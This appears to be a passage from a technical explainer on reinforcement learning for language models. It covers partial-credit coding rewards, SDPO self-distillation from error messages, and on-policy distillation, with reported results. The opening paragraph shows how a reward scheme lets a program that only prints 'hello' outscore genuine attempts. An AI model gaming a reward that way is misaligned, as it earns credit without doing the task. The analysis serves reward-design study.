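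Rewards for even earlier milestones can discourage real attempts. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a program earns 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it runs without crashing, and 0.6 if it prints anything. Passing tests adds the remaining 0.4. Suppose a serious attempt solves the problem 30% of the time and otherwise crashes. Its average reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, while a program that only prints "hello" earns 0.6 every time. Serious attempts earn more on average only when they succeed more than half the time.

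### Learning from an error message

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use error messages, which a reward of 0 discards, to reassess the answers that caused them. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has four steps:

1. The model writes an answer y to a question x.
2. The training program collects feedback f, such as an error message or a failed test. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, f can include that attempt too.
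3. The same model reads the question and the feedback, then computes new probabilities for each token of the original answer. It does not write another answer.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards these new ones.

The loss is the sum of the KL divergences between the two sets of probabilities:

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, earlier tokens) ‖ π(· | x, f, earlier tokens) )

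The training program treats the probabilities with feedback as a fixed target. Each possible next token v then has its own advantage:

A(v) = log( π(v | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(v | x, earlier tokens) )

In one example, the user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes a Python range ending at n + 1, which includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." If this feedback lowers the probability of the "+ 1" token from 0.8 to 0.1, that token gets an advantage of −2.1, while a token whose probability doesn't change gets 0.

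Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. With Qwen3-8B, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers, and recomputing the probabilities took little time compared with generating answers. Training used half of the tests for the same problems used in evaluation, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods compare on new problems.

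The kind of feedback made a large difference. After 60 updates, SDPO reached 39.9% with only the program's output as feedback, 42.6% with only the model's own successful attempts, and 48.3% with both. SDPO still beat GRPO with all the token advantages averaged into one number per answer. The text therefore helped even without separate credit for each token, which improved the result further.

SDPO can also learn from binary rewards alone, by using successful attempts as feedback for failed ones. Hübotter and colleagues compared it with GRPO on four sciences and tool use, with two models and equal training time. After five hours, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%, and SDPO led in seven of the ten comparisons. Most of the average lead came from one comparison, chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. Across the other nine, SDPO's average lead was about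 one percentage point.

Error messages matter most before the first success, when GRPO has nothing to learn from. In a separate experiment, the model worked on one hard problem at a time and trained on the feedback after each batch of attempts. On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in a long conversation. On one problem, only SDPO succeeded, after 321 attempts. The unchanged model almost never solved these problems right after reading the feedback, so the gain came from many small corrections.

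The model must understand the feedback and connect it to its mistake. SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but its advantage grew with model size. A message such as "wrong answer" adds no information to the binary reward, and a misleading message can teach the wrong correction. The model can reinforce its own errors because it provides its own training target. When the target changed freely with the model, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% when the initial model was kept as the target, and up to 50.6% when the target changed slowly.

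### A teacher that grades every token

If a stronger model already exists, it can grade the student's answers without any error message. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each token. The reward for token yₜ is

rₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log π_student(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is −3.9. On average, maximising these rewards minimises the KL divergence from the student to the teacher in the situations the student reaches:

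minimise E_student[ Σₜ ( log π_student(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log π_teacher(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) ) ]

Ordinary distillation trains the student on the teacher's answers, which gives it little practice in recovering from its own mistakes because the teacher rarely makes them. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates grading each token with a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the words that began this mistaken approach, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the earlier text.

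The Qwen3 Technical Report reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. These figures don't include the compute used to produce the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab ran a closer comparison. It trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, so it used 50 to 100 times less compute overall. But producing the teacher still required the full reinforcement learning run, so distillation saved compute only in copying the improvement.

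Thinking Machines Lab also estimated that on-policy distillation takes 9 to 30 times less compute than supervised training on a teacher's answers. The student had already trained on 400,000 of these answers and scored 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. The lab extrapolated that supervised training would need about 2 million answers to reach 70%, but did not run that training. The saving is 9-fold if the teacher's answers already exist and about 30-fold if the teacher has to write them.

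The student learns from the teacher's probabilities, not from the answer to the training problem, so each attempt at the same problem exposes more of the teacher's way of reasoning. In one experiment, the student trained on 5,120 answers to a single maths prompt and approximately matched the teacher on the 2024 AIME.

A model with a higher test score is not always a useful teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have abilities the student has not already encountered in training. The student must also sometimes produce the tokens it needs to learn, because the teacher grades only the student's output. Thinking Machines Lab therefore first used supervised training to teach a model facts from company documents.

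The teacher doesn't have to be stronger in every respect. Supervised training on the company documents lowered the model's score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model then raised it to 83%, and also raised the score on questions about the documents from 36% to 41%.
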